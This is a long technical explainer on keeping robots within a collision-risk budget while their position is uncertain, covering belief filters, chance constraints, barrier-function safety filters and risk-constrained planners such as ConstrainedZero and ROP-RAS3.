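# Keeping a robot within a risk budget while it works out where it is

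## Why a robot may have to find out where it is before it acts

Navigation under a risk limit means moving a robot to a goal while keeping the probability of a forbidden event, usually a collision, below a number set in advance. This is hardest when the robot's own position is uncertain, because a command that is harmless from one spot can cause a crash from another a metre away. Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, tested a free-floating platform, a laboratory stand-in for a robot inside a spacecraft, in a scenario where its cameras have failed and it can locate itself only by bumping into walls. Parts of the workspace are off limits, so the robot also takes a risk when it drifts towards a wall to locate itself.

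More ordinary robots have the same difficulty. GPS does not work under water, and *Belief Space Planning for Risk Signal Temporal Logic via Mixed-Integer Convex Programming* (Han, Verhagen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an inspection robot that has to surface partway through its job to get a position fix. A robot hand with touch sensors in its fingers has to touch an object to learn exactly where it is, and a clumsy touch can knock the object over.

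### Belief, and the filters that compute it

A robot's state is the set of quantities, such as position, heading and velocity, that determine how it will respond to a given command. Sensors give only noisy, partial evidence about the state, so the robot's software keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states the robot might be in, given all commands and measurements so far.

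Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook, build all the usual methods on one recursion, the Bayes filter. It has a prediction step and a correction step:

```
predicted(x) = ∫ p(x | x′, u) · belief(x′) dx′
belief(x)    = η · p(z | x) · predicted(x)
```

Here x′ is the previous state, u the command, z the new measurement, and η a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Prediction applies a model of the robot's motion to the old belief, which usually spreads the distribution because wheels slip and thrusters vary. Correction uses Bayes' rule to multiply the probability of each state by the likelihood of the measurement in that state, which usually narrows the distribution.

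A single reading from a bump sensor can greatly change the robot's belief about where it is. Suppose the sensor is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the figure that Vahs and colleagues use in simulation, and the belief gives a 5 per cent probability that the robot is touching a wall. If the sensor then reports a bump, that probability rises to 0.05 × 0.99 / (0.05 × 0.99 + 0.95 × 0.01), or about 84 per cent. If it reports no bump, the probability that the robot is in the strip beside a wall falls.

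For most robots the integral in the prediction step has no exact solution, so practical filters approximate it. The Kalman filter assumes the belief is Gaussian, a bell curve fully described by a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ. This is exact when motion and measurement are linear and the noise is Gaussian. In the textbook's example, a robot in a hallway is at about the 2 m mark and is commanded to move forward 0.5 m. Wheel slip adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. If the starting uncertainty was also 0.1 m, the predicted position is 2.5 m with a standard deviation of 0.14 m, because variances add. A range sensor whose error has a standard deviation of 0.05 m then measures the distance to a door on the map, which puts the robot at 2.59 m. The filter gives more weight to the source with the smaller variance, so it moves the estimate 89 per cent of the way towards the reading,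 to 2.58 m, and the standard deviation drops to 0.047 m.

In the linear case, the new covariance depends only on the sensor's noise and the predicted covariance, not on the reading. A planner can therefore work out in advance how much a visit to a good sensing spot will narrow the belief, but not what the new mean will be. For nonlinear robots, the extended Kalman filter replaces the true motion and sensor models with straight-line approximations around the current mean. These work well while the belief is narrow but can be badly wrong when it is wide.

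A particle filter represents the belief as a set of sampled states, called particles, instead of a Gaussian. The filter moves each particle through the motion model with its own random noise. When a measurement arrives, it weights each particle by how well it accounts for the reading, then draws a new set in proportion to the weights, so that poor guesses tend to disappear and good ones are duplicated. Gammelli and colleagues put the useful number of particles at around a thousand for many applications. Unlike a Gaussian, the particles can form several separate clusters. A robot that has just bumped into something may be at the left wall or the right one, and a single Gaussian would centre its estimate in the middle of the room, where the robot almost certainly is not.

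### Acting on a belief

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) describes this decision problem mathematically. It consists of hidden states, actions, the probability that each action changes one state into another, the probability that each state produces each observation, and a reward to maximise. The best action depends on the past only through the current belief, so one can treat the belief as the state of a new problem in which nothing is hidden, and control the belief much as one would control a position.

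Planning over beliefs is a much larger problem than planning over known states. A Gaussian belief over n state variables takes n(n + 3)/2 numbers to describe, which is 5 for a point on a floor and 27 for a body with six state variables, while the number of motors stays the same. The belief also changes randomly, because the next belief depends on a measurement the robot has not yet taken. Platt, Tedrake and colleagues point out in *Belief space planning assuming maximum likelihood observations* (2010) that the general problem is PSPACE-complete even with a finite horizon and finitely many states, actions and observations. No fast general method is known for problems in that class.

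This formulation lets a robot plan information-gathering actions, which are worth taking only because they narrow its belief about where it is. Methods that need less computation lose this ability. One common shortcut treats the most likely state as the true one and picks the best action for it. A refinement, QMDP, averages over the current belief but plans as though all uncertainty will vanish after the next step. Platt and colleagues call this a fundamental failing, because a plan that assumes no future uncertainty gives the robot no reason to act to reduce it.

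Reward is also an awkward way to express safety. If the reward includes a penalty for crashing, the engineer has to guess how large the penalty must be to make crashes rare enough, and a planner that maximises average reward will accept a rare disaster if the usual outcome is good. So most work on safe navigation treats the risk limit as a constraint, separate from the reward.

### The risk budget as a distance from the wall

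Under a Gaussian belief about its position, a robot always has some probability of being inside a wall, so no plan can satisfy a rule that requires this probability to be zero. A chance constraint instead requires the probability of the unsafe event to stay below a stated number δ, the risk budget.

For a flat wall the constraint turns into simple geometry. Let a be a unit vector pointing away from the wall and let b fix the wall's position, so that a robot at x is safe when aᵀx ≥ b. The quantity d = aᵀx − b is then the robot's distance from the wall, negative if it is on the wrong side. When x is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, d is Gaussian too. Its mean is m = aᵀμ − b, the distance of the estimated position from the wall, and its standard deviation is σ = √(aᵀΣa), the uncertainty measured at right angles to the wall. Subtracting the mean and dividing by σ gives a standard normal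 variable, and the robot is safe when that variable exceeds −m/σ. By symmetry,

```
Pr[safe] = Φ(m/σ) = ½ · [1 + erf(m / (σ√2))]
```

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal and erf is the error function. Requiring this to be at least 1 − δ gives

```
m ≥ z · σ,   with z = Φ⁻¹(1 − δ)
```

The estimated position has to stay at least z standard deviations from the wall, where z is 2.33 for a risk budget of 1 per cent at a single wall.

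*Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control* (Vahs, Pek and Tumova, 2023), an influential source for the later methods, has a mistaken minus sign in front of the error function in its probability formula. With that sign, a robot would be less safe the farther it was from a wall. The definition of the safe set a page later has the correct sign, but the worked example of a drone near a wall has the wrong one again. Han and colleagues give the same constraint with the correct sign.

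A corridor 4 m wide gives a robot, treated as a point, 2 m on either side of the centre line. The risk budget is 1 per cent. The simplest course is to split it equally between the two walls, which allows 0.5 per cent for each and raises z to 2.576. If the robot's estimated position is exactly on the centre line, m = 2 m for both walls. It may enter only if 2.576σ is at most 2 m, so σ must be at most about 0.78 m.

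A robot with σ = 1 m fails the test even on the centre line, where its probability of being beyond one wall or the other is about 4.6 per cent. Since the centre line is the safest position, steering cannot reduce this risk, and the robot has to localise first.

How strict the limit on σ becomes depends on the budget, though less than one might guess:

| Risk budget | Share for each wall | z | Largest σ on the centre line |
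|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1.645 | 1.22 m |
| 5% | 2.5% | 1.960 | 1.02 m |
| 1% | 0.5% | 2.576 | 0.78 m |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 3.291 | 0.61 m |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 3.891 | 0.51 m |

If the risk budget is cut from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, the robot's belief about its position has to be only a third narrower, because the tails of a bell curve thin out so fast. This result depends on the assumption that the robot's real errors follow a bell curve.

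Han and colleagues describe the belief by its precision, the inverse of the variance, because the precision of a measurement adds to it. The robot in the example starts with a precision of 1 and needs 1.66, which is a standard deviation of 0.78 m. One position reading with a standard deviation of about 1.2 m is enough, even though that sensor is less accurate than the estimate the robot already has. The reading also shifts the mean, so the robot must then line up with the middle of the corridor, and any slip on the way widens the belief again. A standard deviation of 0.78 m leaves no margin for this. At 0.5 m the estimated position can be 0.7 m off centre without exceeding the risk budget, and at 0.2 m it can be almost 1.5 m off, so it is often worth localising somewhat better than the minimum.

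Splitting the risk budget equally between the two walls is convenient, but it is too strict when the position estimate is off centre. Suppose the estimate is 0.5 m to one side, with σ = 0.6 m. The near wall then contributes a risk of 0.62 per cent and the far wall almost none, so the total is well within the budget. The equal split still turns the robot away because 0.62 per cent exceeds the near wall's 0.5 per cent share. A more flexible planner can give the far wall's unused share to the near one.

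The floating platform had the same problem in one of its trials. A passage on the way to its goal was too narrow given how uncertain the platform was about its position, until a bump reduced that uncertainty.

### The light-dark problem

The corridor example leaves out that the robot often has to go somewhere it would not otherwise go to get a better reading. The standard test of whether a planner can handle this is the light-dark problem, which goes back to Platt and colleagues. A robot has to stop at a target in a room. Its position sensor is accurate in one part of the room, as if a lamp stood there, and gets noisier with distance from the lamp. The target is in the dark, so if the robot takes the short path straight there, its belief about its position will be too wide for it to tell whether it has arrived.

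In the one-dimensional version in *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs* (2022), the planners with the highest scores go to the light first and then down to the goal. QMDP heads straight for the goal however wide the belief is, and then rarely chooses to stop there. In *Active Perception and Control from PrSTL Specifications* (2021), which uses another variant, the initial uncertainty was too large for the task to be solved without measurements along the way.

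For safety research the more telling version is one where the light itself is dangerous. Vahs and colleagues use the following layout:

```
-10              -1 0 1                10
|-----------------[===]-----------------|XXXXXX
poor sensing                 best sensing
```

The robot starts anywhere between −10 and 10 with equal probability. Its goal is the stretch from −1 to 1. Everything from 10 upwards is forbidden, and the sensor is most accurate at 10, the edge of the forbidden region.

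The starting belief has a mean of 0, in the middle of the goal, so a controller that uses only the mean would treat the task as finished, although the probability that the robot is in the goal is just 10 per cent. If the robot moves towards the light, the right-hand end of its belief crosses the line at once. With a risk budget of 1 per cent and no measurements, it could move only 0.2 units, out of a possible 20, before using up the budget. The readings it takes on the way therefore have to shrink the belief from the right faster than the motion pushes it over the line.

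Designers can write the detour into the task. One case study in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) forbids the robot to leave an area until its uncertainty is low enough, and makes it slow down whenever its uncertainty is high. Such a rule is not strictly necessary. Han and colleagues found that their planner took the detour without being told to explore, because otherwise the chance constraints were either impossible to satisfy or satisfied by a thinner margin.

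A chance constraint must specify the period it covers, and there are two common choices. A pointwise guarantee bounds the probability that the robot is in an unsafe state at each individual moment, while a mission guarantee bounds the probability that it is in an unsafe state at any point during the task. The corridor calculation is pointwise because it uses the belief at a single instant. A mission guarantee is much harder to give because small risks at many moments add up.

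### Barrier functions and safety filters

Control engineers have a well-developed method for keeping a robot safe when its state is known exactly, and several methods for robots with uncertain states adapt it. The method uses a barrier function h(x), which is positive on safe states, zero on the boundary and negative beyond it. For the right-hand wall of the corridor, with x measured from the centre line, one such function is h(x) = 2 − x.

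Suppose the robot's motion obeys ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where ẋ is the rate of change of the state and the command u enters linearly, as it does for most vehicles. The function h is a control barrier function if in every state some allowed command satisfies

```
∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))
```

The left-hand side is the rate at which h changes under the command u. On the right, α is a continuous, strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0, and most engineers use a positive constant times h. So the condition lets h fall quickly when the robot is far from the boundary, more and more slowly as the robot gets closer, and not at all at the boundary.

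If α is constant and h shrinks at a rate of exactly αh, then h follows h(0)e^(−αt), which never reaches zero. If h shrinks no faster than that, it never falls below this curve, so a robot that starts safe stays safe. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) reaches the same conclusion using a reciprocal function that goes to infinity at the boundary. The condition keeps this function finite at every finite time, so h cannot reach zero.

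To use this on a real machine, engineers let an ordinary controller, designed without any regard for walls, propose a command u_nom. A safety filter then solves a small optimisation problem many times a second, which *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) states in its usual form:

```
minimise    ‖u − u_nom‖²
subject to  ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α h(x)
```

The cost is quadratic in u and the constraint is linear in u, so this is a quadratic program, which computers solve very quickly. For a robot in the corridor whose command is its sideways speed, the program reduces to u ≤ α(2 − x). If α = 1 per second and the proposed speed is 1 m/s towards the wall, the filter leaves the command unchanged until the robot is 1 m from the wall, then reduces it to 0.5 m/s at 0.5 m and to zero at the wall. It does not change commands that move the robot away from the wall.

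The safety guarantee has limits even when the robot knows its state exactly. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which the program has no solution because the safety condition requires more than the motors can deliver. A robot travelling at 2 m/s that can brake at 1 m/s² needs 2 m to stop, so if it is 1.5 m from a wall it will hit it, even though h is still well above zero. A related problem is that when the robot's commands are accelerations, they appear in the second derivative of h but not the first, so the condition has to move up one derivative. Disturbances also weaken the guarantee. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which the robot stays within a relaxed version of the safe set.

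The larger problem for a robot that has not localised is that every term in the program uses the true state x. Substituting the mean of the belief does not solve this. If σ = 1 m and the robot's estimated position is 1.5 m from the wall, the program would allow it to approach at up to 1.5 m/s, even though the probability that it is already past the wall is 6.7 per cent.

### Reaching, staying safe and localising

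A robot that is unsure where it is has to reach its goal, stay safe on the way and localise well enough to do both. Vahs and colleagues argue that the first two objectives already require the third, because neither arrival nor safety can be certified while the robot's belief about its position is too wide.

Staying safe and localising are hard to combine because they work on different timescales. Safety requires small corrections many times a second, while localising requires planning far ahead, because the trip to the light helps only much later. With a fixed amount of computing, a planner that uses short time steps reacts quickly but does not look far enough ahead to find the light, while one that uses long steps finds the light but reacts slowly to the wall.

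Researchers have divided the work in several ways. Some use a single search over possible futures, with the risk budget as a constraint. Others assume the belief is Gaussian and optimise a path through the space of means and covariances, so the plan includes narrowing the belief. Control engineers have applied barrier functions to the belief instead of the state, which protects the robot but, in its basic form, does not send it anywhere to localise. The floating platform runs a separate controller for each job. Some methods use no probabilities. They assume a worst-case limit on the position error and keep the robot safe for every position within that limit, so safety is guaranteed only while the error stays within it.

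## Planning by a single search under a risk limit

The most direct way to plan under a risk limit is to use a single search. Starting from the present belief, the planner simulates sequences of actions, and after each action it simulates the measurements the robot might receive and the belief each would produce. This produces a tree of possible futures. The planner then picks the action with the best average outcome among those whose risk is within the budget. The same calculation covers reaching the goal, staying safe and localising, so engineers do not have to decide in advance when one should take priority over another.

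The main attraction of a single search that simulates sensor readings is that it can find plans that localise the robot before a risky move, without any rule about localising. Suppose a robot is equally likely to be at either of two junctions that look alike. At the first junction the left turn is safe and the right turn ends in a stairwell, and at the second it is the other way round. Turning either way now carries a 50 per cent risk of a fall. The robot also has a sensor that identifies the junction correctly 99 per cent of the time, so taking one reading and then making the matching turn cuts the risk to 1 per cent. If the budget is 0.1 per cent, the robot can keep taking readings until one junction has two more readings in its favour than the other, which brings the risk down to about 0.01 per cent.

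A planner that does not simulate readings cannot find the plan to measure first. The belief after a measurement, averaged over the possible readings, equals the belief before it (50–50 here), so such a planner assigns the measurement no value. Measuring helps because the robot can turn left after one reading and right after the other, and the tree needs a separate branch for each reading to represent that choice. QMDP makes the opposite mistake and assumes the robot will learn its state without measuring.

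### Chance-constrained POMDPs and execution risk

The usual mathematical form is the chance-constrained POMDP. Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024), in *ConstrainedZero*, define it by adding two things to an ordinary POMDP: a set F of failures, each a pair of a state and an action, and a risk budget δ. The task is then

```
maximise    E[ Σ γᵗ · R(bₜ, aₜ) | b₀ ]
subject to  Pr[ (sₜ, aₜ) is in F for some t | b₀ ] ≤ δ
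```

where b₀ is the starting belief, R the reward and γ a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The constraint covers the whole task, so it is a mission guarantee. The probability in it is the execution risk: the chance, from the present belief and under the present plan, of ever failing from now on.

To search a tree, the planner needs the execution risk at every node. Let p be the probability that the next action fails at once. This is easy to compute, because it is the share of the belief that lies in failure states for that action. Let p′ be the probability of failing at some later time. The probability of failing now or later is the sum of the two, less the probability of doing both, which the sum counts twice:

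```
Pr[now or later] = p + p′ − Pr[now and later]
```

If the two failures are independent, the last term is p·p′, and the expression becomes

```
risk = p + (1 − p) · p′
```

The planner can apply this formula from the leaves of the tree back to the root, averaging p′ over the possible measurements at each step.

The independence assumption is often wrong for a robot that is unsure of its position, because the same position error causes the failures at successive moments. If a parked robot's belief puts a 5 per cent probability on its being over a forbidden line, and it stays there for ten steps without taking a reading, the true risk is still 5 per cent because its position doesn't change. The formula gives 1 − 0.95¹⁰, about 40 per cent. The formula can also underestimate the risk, but only slightly. For a fixed sequence of actions, if it gives 1 per cent, the true risk is at most 1.005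 per cent, provided the single-step probabilities are right. So the assumption mostly makes a planner too cautious.

In an exact version, p′ is the probability of failing later given that the robot has not failed now. To compute it, the planner removes the failed part of the belief before simulating the next step. For the parked robot, this leaves no risk after the first step, so the total stays at 5 per cent.

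Moss and colleagues use the approximate version and multiply the later term by a discount factor, which sets how much later failures count. If the factor is below one, the computed value is smaller than the execution risk in the constraint.

### From RAO\* to penalties on cost

Santana, Thiébaux and Williams introduced RAO\*, an early algorithm for this problem, in 2016. It extends AO\*, a classical search for problems in which the planner's choices alternate with outcomes it does not control. According to Moss and colleagues, RAO\* uses heuristic estimates to guide its search through the beliefs the robot can reach, looking for a plan with a high reward while estimating the risk of breaking the constraint. A good risk estimate saves a lot of work because the planner can discard a branch when even an optimistic estimate of its risk exceeds the budget.

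RAO\* needs finite sets of states, actions and observations. A successor, iterative RAO\*, handles continuous states and actions but not continuous observations, such as real-valued readings from a position sensor. A 2022 survey of POMDPs in robotics called for methods that could handle larger problems and longer tasks.

Another group of planners limits expected cost instead of the probability of failure. Lee and colleagues published the first influential version in 2018, and Jamgochian, Corso and Kochenderfer extended it to continuous spaces in 2023. Both use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures instead of building the full tree, and spends most of the simulations on the actions that have done well so far. To enforce the limit, they use a dual method, which subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and adjusts the weight λ during the search. λ rises when the expected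 cost is above the limit, so that later simulations avoid high-cost actions more strongly, and falls when it is below.

Zhitnikov and Indelman (2025), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, point out that dual methods satisfy the constraint only once they have converged, which takes infinite time, while a real robot stops searching after a second or so and acts. In practice the algorithms also change λ after every simulated future, without waiting for the search at the old value to settle. They apply the limit only at the root of the tree, so the plan doesn't account for the robot applying it again when it replans at the next step. A cost limit also differs from a risk budget, because the average cost can stay within the limit despite a few very bad outcomes.

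### ConstrainedZero

ConstrainedZero extended chance constraints to problems with continuous states and observations. It builds on BetaZero, which adapts AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, to planning over beliefs. A neural network is trained offline on simulated runs to predict what a deep search would find, and a shallow search refines its predictions at run time.

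The network takes the mean and standard deviation of the belief as input and has three output heads. The policy head gives a probability for each action, the value head predicts the future reward, and the failure head, which is new in ConstrainedZero, predicts the execution risk. Training alternates between two stages. In the first, many simulated robots run the task in parallel, choosing each action by tree search with the current network. For every step, the program stores the belief, how the search distributed its choices among the actions, the reward collected from then on, and whether the run failed at that step or later. In the second, the network trains on these records. The policy head learns to imitate the search, the value head to predict the stored reward, and the failure head to predict whether the run failed.

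The network receives only the belief's mean and standard deviation, so the failure head can return the same number for a belief with a cluster at each wall as for one broad cluster between the walls. This affects only the estimate of later risk, because the search computes the immediate risk p from the full belief.

At run time, each simulated future passes through the tree as follows:

1. At a belief b, the search scores the actions. A score adds the average reward found so far to a bonus for actions that the policy head favours and the search has seldom tried. The search takes the action with the highest score among those whose estimated risk F(b, a) is within a threshold.
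2. It simulates the action and a measurement and computes the new belief, or sometimes revisits one it has already computed.
3. On reaching a belief that is not yet in the tree, it asks the value and failure heads for estimates and does not simulate any further.
4. It carries both numbers back to the root, combining risks with the formula above, and updates the running averages of reward and risk for every action on the way.
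5. It adjusts the threshold at each belief it passed.

The last step uses adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès developed in 2021 to keep prediction intervals reliable when the data change over time. The threshold starts at the budget δ, and after each update of F(b, a) it moves:

```
err          = 1 if F(b, a) > threshold(b), otherwise 0
threshold(b) ← threshold(b) + κ · (err − δ)
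```

Here κ is a step size. With a budget of 1 per cent, an estimate above the threshold raises the threshold by 0.99κ and an estimate below lowers it by 0.01κ, so it takes 99 estimates below the threshold to undo one above it. The program then keeps the result between the lowest and highest risk among the actions tried at that belief, so at least one action always qualifies. The search uses the larger of this threshold and δ.

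Moss and colleagues tested the planner on a light-dark problem with the light at 10, the goal within 1 of the origin, and moves of one unit up or down. Failure means stopping anywhere else. With a budget of 1 per cent and 100 random seeds, they compared the full method with several reduced versions:

| Version | Failure rate | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Full ConstrainedZero | 0.01 | 13.07 |
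| Threshold fixed at the budget | 0.66 | 27.47 |
| Search without the network | 0.01 | 1.86 |
| Policy head alone, no search | 0.01 | 12.88 |
| Failure head alone, one step ahead | 0.80 | 0.05 |

The version with a fixed threshold earns twice the return of the full method but fails two times in three. Only correct stops earn a reward, and discounting reduces that reward with every step of delay. Dividing the return by the success rate gives about 81 per successful run for the fixed threshold and about 13 for the full method. With the fixed threshold, the robot stops early and is usually wrong, while with the full method it takes the long trip to the light and back.

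The stricter rule, a fixed threshold, gives a less safe robot. Moss and colleagues explain that the search may find no action that meets the threshold. Their program multiplies each action's score by one if the action meets it and by zero if it does not, so when none does, all the scores are zero and the choice no longer depends on risk. During training, the network then learns from those choices.

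The policy head alone does slightly worse than the full method, but the difference is within the statistical error. So on this problem the network had already learned the detour offline, and the search at run time added little. A robot that uses only the failure head, always taking the action with the lowest predicted risk, fails in 80 per cent of runs.

The full method also met its budget on the other two test problems. An aircraft collision-avoidance system had no failures in 100 runs against a budget of 1 per cent, and a planner for storing carbon dioxide underground failed in 5 per cent of runs against a budget of 5 per cent. With a fixed threshold, the failure rates were 3 and 69 per cent. On light-dark, ConstrainedZero achieved a better combination of reward and safety than BetaZero, which penalises failures, did with any penalty between 10 and 1,000.

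These results do not guarantee that the robot stays within its risk budget. The search uses the larger of δ and the adapted threshold, so its limit is never stricter than the budget and may be much looser. If every action at some belief has an estimated risk of 8 per cent, the threshold rises to at least 8 per cent and the robot continues. The convergence theorem for adaptive conformal inference does not prevent this, because it concerns how often the estimate exceeds the threshold. The updates steer that frequency towards δ, which can happen with a high or low threshold. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that adaptation can lead to deviations from the target, and note that leaving it out gives no guarantee either. The measured failure rate is also uncertain, since one failure in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5 per cent.

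This version of light-dark is also an easy test of safety. Moving never counts as a failure, so the trip to the light carries no risk, and a run ends when the robot stops, so an immediate and a later failure cannot both occur. The independence assumption therefore introduces no error here, though it would in the version with a forbidden region beside the light.

### A tree that contains only safe actions

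Zhitnikov and Indelman object instead that in ConstrainedZero, an action that looked safe early in the search can turn out to be dangerous after its rewards have entered the averages all the way up to the root. Their planner removes such actions and corrects the averages.

Zhitnikov and Indelman also use a different constraint, which requires every belief the robot could reach under the plan, whatever its readings, to give safe states a probability of at least 1 − δ. An execution-risk limit averages over readings, so it can allow a plan in which one rare reading reveals that the robot is in great danger. Their constraint rules that plan out. But it bounds each belief separately, so unless δ is zero it gives a pointwise guarantee, not a mission guarantee.

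As the search goes down the tree, it simulates an action and a reading, computes the new belief, and tests it against the constraint. If the belief fails, the search deletes the action and everything below it, subtracts the action's contribution from the values and visit counts of all its ancestors, and tries another action. The robot can always stay still as a last resort.

The repair matters because a search tree estimates an action's value by averaging its simulated returns. Suppose the planner has simulated an action ten times. In seven simulations the robot then acted safely and earned 20 on average, and in three it took a dangerous shortcut and earned 90. The average is 41, which beats a second action that safely earns 30. But the robot will refuse the shortcut when it gets there, so the first action is worth only 20 and the second is better. Zhitnikov and Indelman prove that in a continuous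 action space an ordinary search never stops sampling dangerous actions, so more computing time does not remove the problem.

With this rule, the tree contains only actions that have passed every test so far. The robot can stop the search at any time and get an action that is safe relative to the tree built so far, whereas a dual method would need to converge first. However, an action tried with three simulated readings has passed the test only for those three.

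The planner also tests the belief after the action but before the measurement, to cover readings it has not simulated. By the law of total probability, the risk in that belief is the average of the risks after all possible readings, each weighted by its probability. If this average exceeds δ, at least one reading must lead to a belief that breaks the limit, and the planner can reject the action without finding out which. An action can pass this test even if some readings would break the limit. For example, if a reading with a probability of 99 per cent leaves a risk of 0.2 per cent and the only other reading leaves a risk of 80 per cent, the average is just under 1 per cent. The planner therefore tests the belief both before and after the measurement.

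Zhitnikov and Indelman also prove that a version of the algorithm converges to the best value among safe plans, and that the probability of a given error shrinks exponentially as the number of simulated futures grows. They treat the cloud of particles as the exact belief, and they assume bounded rewards and an action sampler that can get arbitrarily close to the best action. They also assume that if the sampled version of the constraint converges, it converges to the right value, but they leave proving this for future work and give no convergence rate for the constraint. Motion errors must also be bounded, because with Gaussian motion noise every action would eventually produce an unsafe sampled belief and the search would delete every action.

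### What the experiments found

The collision counts and returns below come from the preprint of the same title (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2024). The baseline in the first two tests is the 2023 dual method, changed to also check beliefs before the measurement. Both planners had a risk budget of zero, so every particle had to be safe. This is possible because the starting belief and the motion noise are bounded.

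In the first test, a robot vacuum cleaner has to localise in a familiar room with a range sensor and reach an exit, while keeping clear of a forbidden rectangle and a staircase. Neither planner had a collision in 70 runs, but the dual method never reached the exit. Its mean squared distance from the goal at the end was 830, against 57 for the new planner. Zhitnikov and Indelman attribute this to the dual method's averaging, in which dangerous actions that the search has merely tried out still raise the estimated risk of the actions leading up to them. When the risk limit is zero, the penalty weight λ keeps rising, and the best way to keep the average risk low is to move to a place where even a badly chosen action does no harm. The robot therefore retreats as far from the forbidden area as it can.

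The second test is a dangerous light-dark problem on a line. The robot starts somewhere between 6 and 8, and its goal is the stretch from −0.75 to 0.75. The light is at 2, with a pit around it from 1 to 3, and a cliff is at −0.75. Some moves are long enough to jump over the pit, but the starting belief is wider than the safe landing area, so a robot that jumps immediately may fall. With only 15 simulated futures per decision, the dual method crashed in 16 of 70 runs and the new planner in none.

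The new planner's average return was lower than the baseline's, −115 against −76, although the abstract reports better returns throughout. Part of that gap is expected, because a robot that won't jump before it knows where it is takes longer to reach the goal. The dual method is also at a particular disadvantage with so few simulated futures, because it has little time to adjust its penalty on risk.

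The third test isolates the check before the measurement. A robot has to knock a puck into a hole while keeping itself and the puck out of forbidden areas. Each row of the table covers 20 runs with 1,500 simulated futures per decision:

| Allowed risk in each belief | Check before the measurement | Runs without collision | Runs in which the puck reached the hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | yes | 30% | 85% |
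| 30% | yes | 70% | 80% |
| 30% | no | 30% | 90% |
| 0% | yes | 100% | 0% |
| 0% | no | 20% | 90% |

Without the check, the robot still collided in 80 per cent of runs when the planner's risk budget was zero. Every belief in the planner's tree was safe, but the tree contained too few readings to represent what could happen. Any guarantee that holds only relative to the tree is therefore seriously limited. With the check, the planner stayed within the zero budget but never completed the task.

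In a fourth test, the robot moved among many tiny obstacles, and its planner allowed a risk of 20 per cent in each belief. When the planner kept the particles that had already collided, it reached a belief from which it had rejected every action, including staying still, because a particle inside an obstacle stays there when the robot does not move. When it removed those particles first, on the grounds that a robot still running cannot have crashed, it always had a safe option, but the robot still collided in 18 of 50 runs. According to the published version of the paper, keeping the second set of beliefs at most doubles the computing time.

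Zhitnikov and Indelman did not run ConstrainedZero in these tests, so there is no direct comparison between the two planners. They object that nobody knows how far off the network's failure estimates are on a real robot, and that a network large enough to be accurate may be slow.

### How far ahead a search can see

The most common objection to a single search is that it cannot look far enough ahead. Zhitnikov (2024) explains in the doctoral thesis *Simplification for Efficient Decision Making Under Uncertainty with General Distributions* that the number of beliefs grows exponentially with the number of steps, because every belief in the tree branches into all the possible actions, and every action into all the possible readings. With three actions and five sampled readings for each, a full tree ten steps deep has more than 500 billion beliefs at its lowest level. Monte Carlo tree search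 explores only a small part of such a tree, but it still has to sample a good long sequence by chance before it can favour it.

In the light-dark problem that Moss and colleagues used, the trip back from the light takes ten moves, in addition to the trip there. Their search without the network earned a return of only 1.86, and the trained value head made up the difference by estimating the value of the deeper part of the tree in place of searching it. Vahs and colleagues make the same objection to single searches, and compared several with their separate controllers.

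Liang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Think Fast and Far*, put the practical limit of existing online planners at about 15 steps and present a planner, ROP-RAS3, that looks hundreds or thousands of steps ahead. It relies partly on a path planner for robots whose position is known exactly, which finds collision-free paths in microseconds. ROP-RAS3 draws a possible position from the belief, draws a target such as the goal or a landmark where the robot can get a position fix, and uses the path between them as a single long action, so a detour of a hundred moves becomes one branch of the search tree.

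The second ingredient removes the comparison of all actions at each belief. ROP-RAS3 changes the objective by adding a penalty for departing from a reference policy, written π̄ below, which chooses these long paths at random. With the penalty, the best policy has an exact formula:

```
π(a | b)  ∝  π̄(a | b) · exp(β · Q(b, a))
```

Here Q(b, a) is the expected future reward of action a, and β sets how strongly reward outweighs the reference policy. The planner can estimate everything it needs by averaging over sampled actions, so the amount of computation depends on the number of samples rather than the total number of actions.

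Liang and colleagues ran each method 30 times on every problem. In a light-dark problem, ROP-RAS3 reached the goal in 97 per cent of runs, against 57 per cent for POMCP, a standard tree search. Another problem was a maze with danger zones, where the robot gets a position reading only at landmarks and needs at least 100 moves. There ROP-RAS3 succeeded in 80 or 90 per cent of runs, depending on how it chose its targets, and POMCP in none. A version of POMCP that used the same long paths also failed every time, so the paths alone do not explain ROP-RAS3's success. On the hardest problem, in which a robot arm clears a shelf to retrieve a can, ROP-RAS3 succeeded in 70 per cent of runs and the next best method in 10 per cent.

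This answers much of the objection about short horizons, but the designer specifies which places are informative for ROP-RAS3. In one setting, the planner also samples landmarks more often when the belief is wide. The search still determines whether a detour is worth taking, but the usefulness of landmarks is built in.

ROP-RAS3 has no chance constraint and accounts for collisions and danger zones only through penalties in the reward. In a demonstration on a real mobile robot, Liang and colleagues set a reward of 800 for reaching the goal, a penalty of 800 for hitting a pedestrian, and a penalty of 1 for each step. Replacing a success with a collision therefore lowers the total reward by 1,600, and a 1 per cent chance of doing so lowers the expected total by 16. If we ignore discounting and the reference policy, the planner will accept an extra percentage point of risk of hitting the pedestrian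 whenever that saves more than 16 steps.

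## Planning paths through Gaussian beliefs

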